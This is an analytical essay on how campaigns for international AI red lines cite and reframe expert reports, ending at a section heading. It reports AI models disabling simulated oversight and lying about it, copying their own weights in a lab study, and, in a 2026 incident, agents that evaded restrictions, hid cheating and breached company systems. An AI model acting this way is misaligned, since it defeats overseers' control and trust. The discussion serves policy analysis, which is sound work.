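# How campaigns for AI red lines use expert assessment reports

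## What expert assessments and AI red lines are

An AI red line is a specific use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that an international agreement would prohibit in all circumstances. Proposed red lines include AI systems copying themselves without human permission or helping people design weapons of mass destruction. Most AI regulation, by contrast, lets companies go ahead with a system once they have met duties such as testing or disclosure. Campaigns for red lines ask governments to agree on these prohibitions internationally and enforce them. One campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 and called for an agreement by the end of 2026.

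Campaigners have to show that the dangers are real, and they often use reports by panels of scientists to do so. Two bodies publish such reports regularly. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report (from here on, the AI Safety Report). The other is a 40-member United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. Their reports are hard for campaigns to use because they state openly how much is unknown and do not recommend any policy, let alone a ban. Both bodies also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

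### Three kinds of document

Scientists' views on AI reach governments through several kinds of documents, which are easy to confuse, partly because the same people write many of them. In an expert assessment, appointed experts review the evidence and state how strong it is. A consensus statement is a short text that scientists sign to declare a shared view, often with a demand. A commissioned review is a report that a government orders from outside experts but does not have to endorse.

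| | Who orders it | Who writes it | Who approves the text | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert assessment | Governments together, through a summit or a UN resolution | Appointed experts | The experts | No, for the two standing AI bodies |
| Consensus statement | Nobody, or the host of a meeting | The scientists who take part | The same scientists | Yes, and it often does |
| Commissioned review | One government or public office | Outside experts | The experts; the client may accept or ignore it | Yes, and advice is usually the point |

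The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, came close to the last type, although its client was not a government. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the group was "policy-oriented" and finished its work in 2024 with a report called *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members proposed a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel that, unlike the advisory body, is not free to make recommendations. The UN General Assembly set up both in 2025.

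The AI Safety Report is also a borderline case, because the UK government commissioned it and the Crown holds the copyright. It still counts as an expert assessment because the governments at an international summit initiated it, and its writers control the text and make no policy recommendations.

### The International AI Safety Report

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments announced that they wanted a shared evidence base on advanced AI. On 17 May 2024, the UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

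A yearly report soon proved too slow. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* that significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks, so the team began publishing shorter updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. It was published on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian government's web page on the series, *Second key update* (2025), which still listed only two updates when officials revised it in June 2026. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

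*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing team of more than 30 people working under the chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers respond to these comments by making the changes they consider appropriate.

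Governments take part in *International AI Safety Report 2026* through its advisory panel. According to the report's web summary (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member. The nominees give only technical feedback and endorse no policy. No government has to approve the wording, whereas governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. This arrangement gives the writers more freedom but somewhat less authority. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work. A campaigner can truthfully report that over 100 experts contributed, but not that some 30 governments agree with the findings.

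The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops four topics from the 2025 edition: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It groups the remaining risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two groups include several candidates for red lines: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A campaign against AI-assisted weapons design will therefore find a chapter on its subject in the 2026 edition, but one based on privacy will need the 2025 edition or another source.

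### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than for their governments or employers. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could bias them.

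More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March, the 40 members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

Two limits in the UN Panel's mandate affect campaigns. First, its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may inform governments' decisions about AI but may not tell them which decisions to take. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum that also has no regulatory powers. Second, the General Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain, so campaigners who want a ban on autonomous weapons cannot expect it to assess those weapons.

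The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page presents it as a common starting point for the Dialogue in Geneva a few days later. The findings represent a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. This arrangement makes it possible for 40 people from very different countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, to publish together. It also means that not every member necessarily agrees with a given sentence, and a campaigner who bases a demand on one sentence cannot know which members would have left it out.

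Between annual reports, the members may issue thematic briefs. They published the first on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) breached the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long linked to loss of control: an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings allow it to do so. All three had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

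The second brief, in November, covered a very different subject: how countries can build AI capacity. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in a UN innovation library, the brief's main finding is that developing frontier models is only one of several routes to that capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the members also wrote of ensuring effective guardrails for frontier models before and during deployment, which comes fairly close to advice. The topic reflects the mandate, which covers the opportunities of AI as well as its dangers. The next annual report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, after the Global Call's deadline.

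### Consensus statements: IDAIS and Singapore

Some of the scientists who write the assessments have also made recommendations in consensus statements. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings of AI scientists from several countries, including China. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Beijing Academy of AI hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Bengio attended, as did two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI.

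In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the participants proposed five red lines, and described the list as incomplete:

- AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance.
- They should not take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence.
- They should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
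- They should not be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- They should not be able to mislead their designers or regulators consistently about whether they might cross any of the other lines.

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are imprecise, so a treaty that banned these things in all circumstances would first have to define what counts as undue or substantial. The participants themselves asked for methods to make the lines testable before systems come close to crossing them.

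The scientists also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to make access to global markets depend on compliance with common standards. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The scientists also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They based these demands on the premise that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Despite that uncertainty, they asked for prohibitions, which the standing assessments have no mandate to do.

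The Singapore Consensus is a less typical case. It began with a meeting on 26 April 2025 that drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out what researchers broadly agreed should be studied. An updated version, with contributors from 13 countries, followed a second meeting in May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the text as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". It is far longer than most consensus statements and has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

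It treats red lines as a research problem. One of its priorities is to assess the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems that could undermine human control, and to define clear red lines that people can apply in practice. Campaigners can cite it to show that experts agree somebody should work out where such lines lie, which is a narrower claim than the Beijing statement makes. Bengio and colleagues go further in places, for instance when they write that better science needs robust standards and policy frameworks to match, but they do not name a use of AI that governments should ban.

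The contributors to the 2026 text include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and also of the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign for limits on advanced AI, so a campaigner who cites it may be citing a colleague's work. The overlap among the scientists is larger. Bengio and Yao both attended the Beijing meeting and sit on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio also chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Yao is a senior adviser to the 2026 AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement among these four documents is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources.

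### Four forms of hedge

A hedge is wording that limits a claim. The AI assessments use four kinds, which differ in how much of the claim a campaigner can still use.

The most familiar qualifier is a word for probability or confidence. On the years up to 2030, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau". In the same sentence, they also called it plausible that progress will continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. They gave no probability for any of the three outcomes, so people with opposite views can each accurately quote the part that supports them. The IPCC addresses this problem with calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for degrees of likelihood or confidence. In 2026, the AI Safety Report instead drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

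Other hedges are conditions. The UN Panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The Panel added that "if this rate of improvement continues", AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The doubling is a measurement, but the claim about future tasks is a projection, and quoting it without the "if" clause would turn it into an unconditional prediction.

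An assessment may also record disagreement among experts. The UK government summarised one finding of the interim report of May 2024 as "Experts disagree on the expected pace of future progress", with opinions running from slow to extremely rapid. Experts also had "different views" on whether humanity could lose control of AI with catastrophic results. These statements describe a split among researchers in the spring of 2024, so anyone who quotes them now, for or against a ban, is quoting opinion from before most of the systems in current use existed.

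Finally, experts may state that an assurance is missing. The UN Panel wrote in July 2026 that "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and added that evidence was accumulating of cases in which agents already do. The February 2026 AI Safety Report similarly notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A missing guarantee weakens the claim that AI is safe, unlike "plausible", "if" and "experts disagree", which weaken claims about what AI will do. Campaigners can therefore quote it in full without undermining their case. However, it does not establish that harm is likely, and hardly any technology comes with a scientific guarantee.

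In its September brief on the Hugging Face incident, the UN Panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each cite only the part that supports their view.

### Information politics

Political scientists have studied why campaigners in other fields want such documents. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, examines international networks of activists on human rights, the environment and violence against women. These networks have no armies, little money and no power to pass laws. Part of their influence comes from what Keck and Sikkink called information politics, which means finding credible, politically useful facts and getting them quickly to people who can act on them. Governments that would rather not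 hear about a problem then learn of it from a source they find hard to dismiss.

For this to work, the information has to be reliable and well documented, or opponents will discredit both it and the network. It also has to be timely and dramatic to get attention. Keck and Sikkink observed that these requirements can conflict. Expert assessments are strong on reliability and documentation. A report by 40 appointed scientists, or by a team with more than 100 expert contributors, gives a small campaign credibility it could not produce itself.

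Publishers time the assessments for political meetings, so campaigners have new material when ministers gather. The interim AI Safety Report came out in the same month as the Seoul summit, and the two full editions came out before the summits in Paris and India. The UN Panel's July report came out days before the Geneva Dialogue, and its November brief came out just before a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown.

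Hedges in expert assessments make it harder for campaigners to present the dangers dramatically. Keck and Sikkink describe a similar problem in the campaign against tropical deforestation. Campaigners could not resolve the scientific uncertainty about, for example, the role of forests in regulating the climate, so some of them spoke instead about the people who lived in the forests and were losing their livelihoods. This case for action did not depend on how the scientific questions were answered. Campaigners for AI red lines can likewise argue from the assessments, doubts included, or from things that have already happened, such as the breach at Hugging Face. But the most serious dangers on their lists have not happened anywhere yet, so there are no victims to point to, and campaigners have to rely on what the experts think might happen.

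## How campaigns cite and frame the reports

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a text of about 180 words, appeals to "many experts" but names none and cites no documents. Its organisers put their evidence in a long FAQ on the same website and have updated it since the launch.

The text begins with AI's potential to advance human wellbeing. The organisers then warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment. They write that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, yet people are giving those systems more freedom to act. They ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

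Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organise the campaign with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa announced it at a high-level UN meeting on 22 September 2025. The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations, and the website now reports over 300 and over 90. Some signatories, including Bengio, also write the assessments. Others are eminent in other fields, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the actor Stephen Fry. The press release presents this breadth as a strength. It probably is one for a political demand, but signatures from people outside the field are not evidence of what AI systems can do.

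In the FAQ, the organisers give ten examples of possible red lines. Six concern how people use AI: for nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, the exploitation of children and large-scale manipulation. The other four concern what AI systems can do, and would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
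- the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation
- systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them

The organisers do not endorse any of these examples. They leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Among other steps, they suggest that the UN Panel publish a brief on the subject. Leaving the definitions open makes the Call easier to sign, but it also means the evidence in the FAQ supports a general need for limits, and nobody can check whether it justifies a particular ban until that ban is drafted.

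### Checking the Global Call's claims

The Call relies most openly on expertise when it warns about human control. It says that many experts, including some at the forefront of AI development, warn that if nobody intervenes, "it will become increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control in the coming years". The organisers cite no source, but the claim is easy to support. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of its co-founders, Wojciech Zaremba. Bengio and colleagues also report that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible.

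The same passage, however, also describes experts who find such outcomes implausible, either because AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two groups disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The Call mentions only the worried experts, though it does keep the condition "left unchecked" and predicts growing difficulty in maintaining control rather than certain loss of it.

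CIVICUS Lens omits both qualifications in its introduction to *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview about the campaign. It writes that governments need to establish safeguards "before advanced AI systems surpass meaningful human control". This wording assumes that control will be lost at some point.

The organisers also write in the FAQ that the 2026 AI Safety Report "has recognized red lines as an emerging governance concept". The relevant passage is one row in a table of nine methods for reducing AI risks. Bengio and colleagues define red lines as "specific boundaries expressed as capabilities, impact, or types of use" and add that the concept appears in public statements, initiatives and regulation. The organisers leave out the row's last sentence, which is about the limitations of red lines, "including challenges around consensus and enforceability".

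In the AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues cite three documents to support the statement that the concept of red lines is in use: the 2024 Beijing statement, the European Union's AI Act and the Global Call's own website. The campaign is therefore citing the report for a recognition based partly on the campaign's own website. "Recognized" is defensible if it means that Bengio and colleagues listed red lines among existing ideas. They did not find that red lines work or that governments should adopt them, and their mandate would not have allowed them to recommend adoption.

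The word "emerging" does not appear in that row. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, does use it, describing intolerable-risk thresholds and red lines as an "emerging area in AI safety discourse". Part of its evidence is again the popularity of the idea, as it cites the Global Call, which has "gained traction" with signatories around the world.

The FAQ's most specific prediction concerns AI systems that copy themselves. Citing a 2024 safety evaluation by Google DeepMind, the organisers write that experts forecast AI systems could become able to replicate and spread on the internet "as early as late 2025", with a median forecast of 2027. They keep the word "could" and give the median, which shows that 2025 was an early estimate. They leave out how many experts made forecasts, how widely the forecasts varied and what would have counted as replication.

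The earliest date, late 2025, was too early, at least for reliable replication outside the laboratory. In the 2026 AI Safety Report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the opportunity.

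The median forecast date, 2027, has not yet arrived. The replication tests that Bengio and colleagues present in detail used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the results do not establish what the models of December 2026 can do. The organisers have added events from 2026 to the FAQ but have not revised the forecast. They still list "as early as late 2025" among the reasons to act quickly, without saying whether it came true.

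The forecast lost more detail as it spread. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* cites only "some forecasts" that AI systems could begin replicating online as early as 2025. It doesn't name the experts or Google DeepMind, so readers cannot look up the source. It also changes the claim from when systems might be *able* to replicate to when they might start doing it. The word "could" remains, but it now applies to a more alarming event. Climate campaigners similarly shortened an IPCC finding to the slogan "12 years".

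The 2026 AI Safety Report came out after the Call, so it was not the source of the campaign's original claims, but it covers many of the same topics. The table compares four of those claims with the report.

| Claim by the Global Call's organisers | What Bengio and colleagues found | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Some advanced AI systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior" | Researchers elicited relatively simple deception in laboratories. The systems typically failed in basic ways, or people detected them. | Dropped: the laboratory setting |
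| Leading companies rate their newest models as a medium to high risk for biological misuse | Companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons | Dropped: the ratings were partly a precaution |
| Developers indicate that their latest models "are approaching dangerous capability thresholds" | Several developers reported early warning alerts, or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold | Kept |
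| Recent deaths and delusions are "only early glimpses of far greater dangers that lie ahead" | Loss of control has an uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity | Dropped: a possible danger became a certain one |

The organisers carelessly left the press release's sentence about greater dangers unhedged, though they hedged the next one, about thresholds. Later events, most clearly the breach at Hugging Face, have strengthened the claim about harmful behaviour.

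The organisers quote companies more precisely than they quote scientists. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The organisers' FAQ quotes that condition in full, but elsewhere it cites the same summit for the claim that major companies "have already acknowledged the need for red lines". A developer that reaches one of its own thresholds can add safeguards and continue, which a red line would not allow. The companies agreed to something considerably weaker than the campaign wants, although their thresholds could be a starting point for it.

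### Signed declarations as scientific consensus

The organisers list two documents under the heading "Scientific Consensus", the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018 and the Beijing statement of 2024. Hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations supported the Universal Guidelines. Their "termination principle" requires shutting down any AI system that humans can no longer meaningfully control. Both documents are declarations that include demands, not assessments of evidence.

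A consensus reported in an assessment is stronger evidence of expert agreement than one claimed in a declaration. Assessors look at the research as a whole, including work by people who disagree, while people who disagree with a declaration do not sign it. The campaign's organisers took the label "consensus" from the Beijing participants, who called their own text a consensus statement. The organisers also name and date both documents and write that the Beijing participants "explicitly" call for red lines, so an attentive reader can tell that this is a demand. The organisers of the Beijing meeting chose a more exact headline, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

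Supporters of the campaign make a broader claim in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on an OECD website, where they write that "an international consensus on this challenge is growing". As evidence, they cite the scientists' dialogues, a public consultation before the Paris summit, a poll of civil society groups, the Seoul summit and the Singapore Consensus. They correctly quote the Singapore text as stressing "technical 'red lines' or 'risk thresholds'", but they introduce the quotation with "likewise", right after a series of calls for red lines, although the text is a research agenda. The post ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily the OECD's, but anyone who shares the link without it gives the argument some of the OECD's authority.

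AI researchers disagree about whether red lines are good policy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews that included questions about red lines for AI systems that do AI research on their own. Such red lines would be close to the self-improvement ban proposed in Beijing. The participants were divided, and even supporters saw difficulties. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger that prompted it. Another thought that a line drawn too early could handicap beneficial development. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". These interviews are a better guide to opinion on red lines than a list of signatures, because they include people who would not have signed.

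Other campaigns also quote declarations. In a petition about the AI summit in India, PauseAI Australia, a volunteer group that grew out of a protest in Melbourne, quoted a statement from the scientists' 2025 meeting in Shanghai that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The group attributed the statement to a "consensus of leading AI safety researchers". Bengio and colleagues reviewed similar evidence a few months later and agreed that models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But they also wrote that systems at the time did not consistently show such capabilities in deployment and could not yet combine them over long periods. A petition has room for perhaps one sentence from scientists, and the one quoted here is qualified only by the word "some".

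The wider PauseAI movement, which wants a global treaty to stop the training of more powerful systems, describes expert opinion more loosely. It writes on its website that "many scientists and industry leaders agree that a Pause is necessary" and, in the same sentence, puts American public support for a pause at 64 to 69 percent. It gives no figure for the scientists, whose opinion would be better evidence on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

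The Future of Life Institute used scientific agreement in a different way in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such systems safely and keep them under control. The signatories warn of dangers up to human extinction, but their demand requires scientific agreement only for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. An assessment that records a split among experts does little for a campaigner who claims a consensus on danger, but it fits this demand because a split means the condition for lifting the ban has not been met.

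ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, works mainly through politicians. Its *2025 Impact report* states that the organisation briefed over 200 parliamentarians "without mincing words". It also built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by Andrea, adds that the organisation's work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and two from the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. ControlAI counts its supporters among lawmakers much as the Global Call counts Nobel laureates, and each new supporter makes it easier to approach the next. The lawmakers' support is good evidence that the subject is politically respectable, but not of how likely the threat is, since they learned about it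 partly from ControlAI.

One of those lawmakers submitted an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill in 2026. ControlAI (2026) quotes the amendment's description of superintelligent AI as systems that "can autonomously compromise national security", evade human control and destabilise relations between countries. The unhedged "can" is appropriate in a definition, which sets out what a system would have to be able to do to count as superintelligent, whether or not anyone ever builds one. Once the wording is in a law, though, readers could easily mistake it for an official finding that such systems exist or are on their way.

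All three groups in these examples relied on signatures and supporters. The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's reports are less convenient for them, but some campaigners use them anyway. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites page 101 of the 2025 AI Safety Report in a footnote. A page number is easy to add and lets a sceptical official quickly check the wording against the report.

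### The Gladstone report

A commissioned review can also gain authority from the government that paid for it. In autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the US State Department commissioned a study of the security risks of advanced AI. It chose Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm founded the year before to write such reports and brief officials. The fee was $250,000, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). The firm's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official.

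According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, they talked to more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity specialists and national security officials in several countries. GZERO Media reported that they asked these people which risks kept them awake at night. Such interviews are a good way to collect worries, but they cannot show how common the worries are, because people who aren't worried have little to contribute.

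Unlike the two standing assessments, the report makes many recommendations. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) describes a plan in stages. The US government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, and use the time gained to build basic oversight. A new regulatory agency would then enforce a legal regime at home, which the United States would finally extend to other countries. Gladstone measured the trade-offs in "AI breakout timelines", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the best existing ones. According to CDO Magazine, the measures also included limits on the computing power companies use for training, tighter controls on chip manufacturing and more money for safety research.

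In a disclaimer on the first page of *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) state that they produced the document for review by the State Department, that they are responsible for its contents, and that their views are not those of the department or the US government. The department had therefore paid for the report without adopting its conclusions. Campaigners can fairly cite the commission to show that some American officials took the subject seriously enough to spend money on it before most people had heard of chatbots.

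Promotion and news coverage soon gave the official connection more weight. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reprinted a promotional text that opens with the State Department's commission and then promises a "first-of-its-kind, government-wide Action Plan". Gladstone proposed that plan to the government, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the government's own. TweakTown's story correctly introduced the report as "commissioned by the US State Department", but three sentences later called it "The US State Department report".

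The most quoted finding was also the most serious. TheStreet kept two hedges, writing that AI "could" pose an extinction-level threat to the human species *if* it remains unregulated. Egan, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a CNN story that other outlets republished, opens by attributing the warning to a report "commissioned by the US State Department". It then says the report "flatly states" what the most advanced systems could do in a worst case. The headline includes "could" and "State Dept.-commissioned", both accurate, but it leaves out the worst case and adds the demand that the US "must intervene". Although every part of the headline has a basis in the report, readers who saw only the headline would probably have concluded that the State Department was warning of human extinction and wanted action.

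TheStreet asked an outsider, David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, for his opinion of the report. He found "a lot of hype" in it but also "a lot of real-world threats", and according to the headline, he thought the plan was a good one. His answer separates whether the danger is as great as Gladstone claims from whether the proposed measures are sensible, two questions that the official label tends to merge.

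### The chair's words and the report's

Journalists and campaigners often find it easier to quote the AI Safety Report's well-known chair, Bengio, than its text. He can speak plainly and recommend policies in interviews, while the report may not recommend any. The Global Call's list of signatories describes him as chair of the report, under its earlier name, and gives his university post. The press release mentions only his Turing Award, which is more careful because he signed as an individual.

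On 7 February 2025, Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) covered Bengio's presentation of the report's first full edition in Paris. The headline attributes a warning to the report, but the story opens with Bengio's own warning that the race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects. According to the photo caption, the report "pushed for tighter regulations", but the report recommended no policies.

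A year later, on the day the second edition came out, Bengio told a journalist that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that "we can't be in total denial about those risks" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The report partly supports him, because it describes new experimental evidence of deception and of models that recognise when someone is testing them. But he and his co-authors also wrote that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether such capabilities would grow into a risk of loss of control. A campaigner who quotes only the interview leaves out this caveat. It would be misleading to present the quotation as a finding of the 100 experts rather than as Bengio's own statement.

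People who aren't campaigning make similar mistakes. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, states that the 2026 edition "recommends" layering several approaches to managing risk. Bengio and colleagues wrote that layering "offers more robust risk management", which is a judgement about what works. The difference between that judgement and advice is small, so the mistake is easy to understand. The difference is larger for a campaign, because none of the report's judgements about effectiveness amounts to a recommendation to prohibit anything.

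A short summary can still be accurate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers the UN Panel's July 2026 report in a few lines and restates the evidence dilemma in one sentence. That sentence is as urgent as most campaign material, but it names the source, keeps the "may" in "may be too late" and claims no more than the Panel's 40 members wrote.

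## The case that hedged findings strengthen calls for prohibition

Unlike campaigners who cut the hedges out of expert reports, some supporters of red lines think doubt can strengthen their case. They argue that officials believe cautious experts more readily than they believe campaigners, that a government takes a risk by waiting for certainty, and that companies should have to show that a system is safe before they build it.

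### The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a good test of this position because it combines a serious finding with a large hedge. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The Panel drew on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

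The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two readings of the incident in its press release. The more ordinary one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do, which would be a reason for better security rather than a ban. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. Today's safeguards might then fail once agents can understand and plan around them. Campaigners for prohibition need the graver reading, since better security alone would not solve that problem.

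The members gave no estimate of how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They also wrote that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones. These statements are consistent, and neither implies that control will hold or that it will fail, though opponents of regulation sometimes argue as if a lack of proof that it will fail meant that it will hold. Supporters of prohibition therefore have to explain why an open question and one worrying incident are enough to act on.

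The brief contains no recommendations. The members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and offered these approaches as options for governments. The headline of a UN News story republished by Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), presents the options as a demand. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, named incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as practices to build on, but warned that they may not be enough for more capable agents. Airlines and power stations are allowed to operate under such practices, so the comparison supports strict regulation at least as well as it supports a ban. Critics including Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, blame corporate oversight more than the technology.

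### Why a cautious source can persuade more

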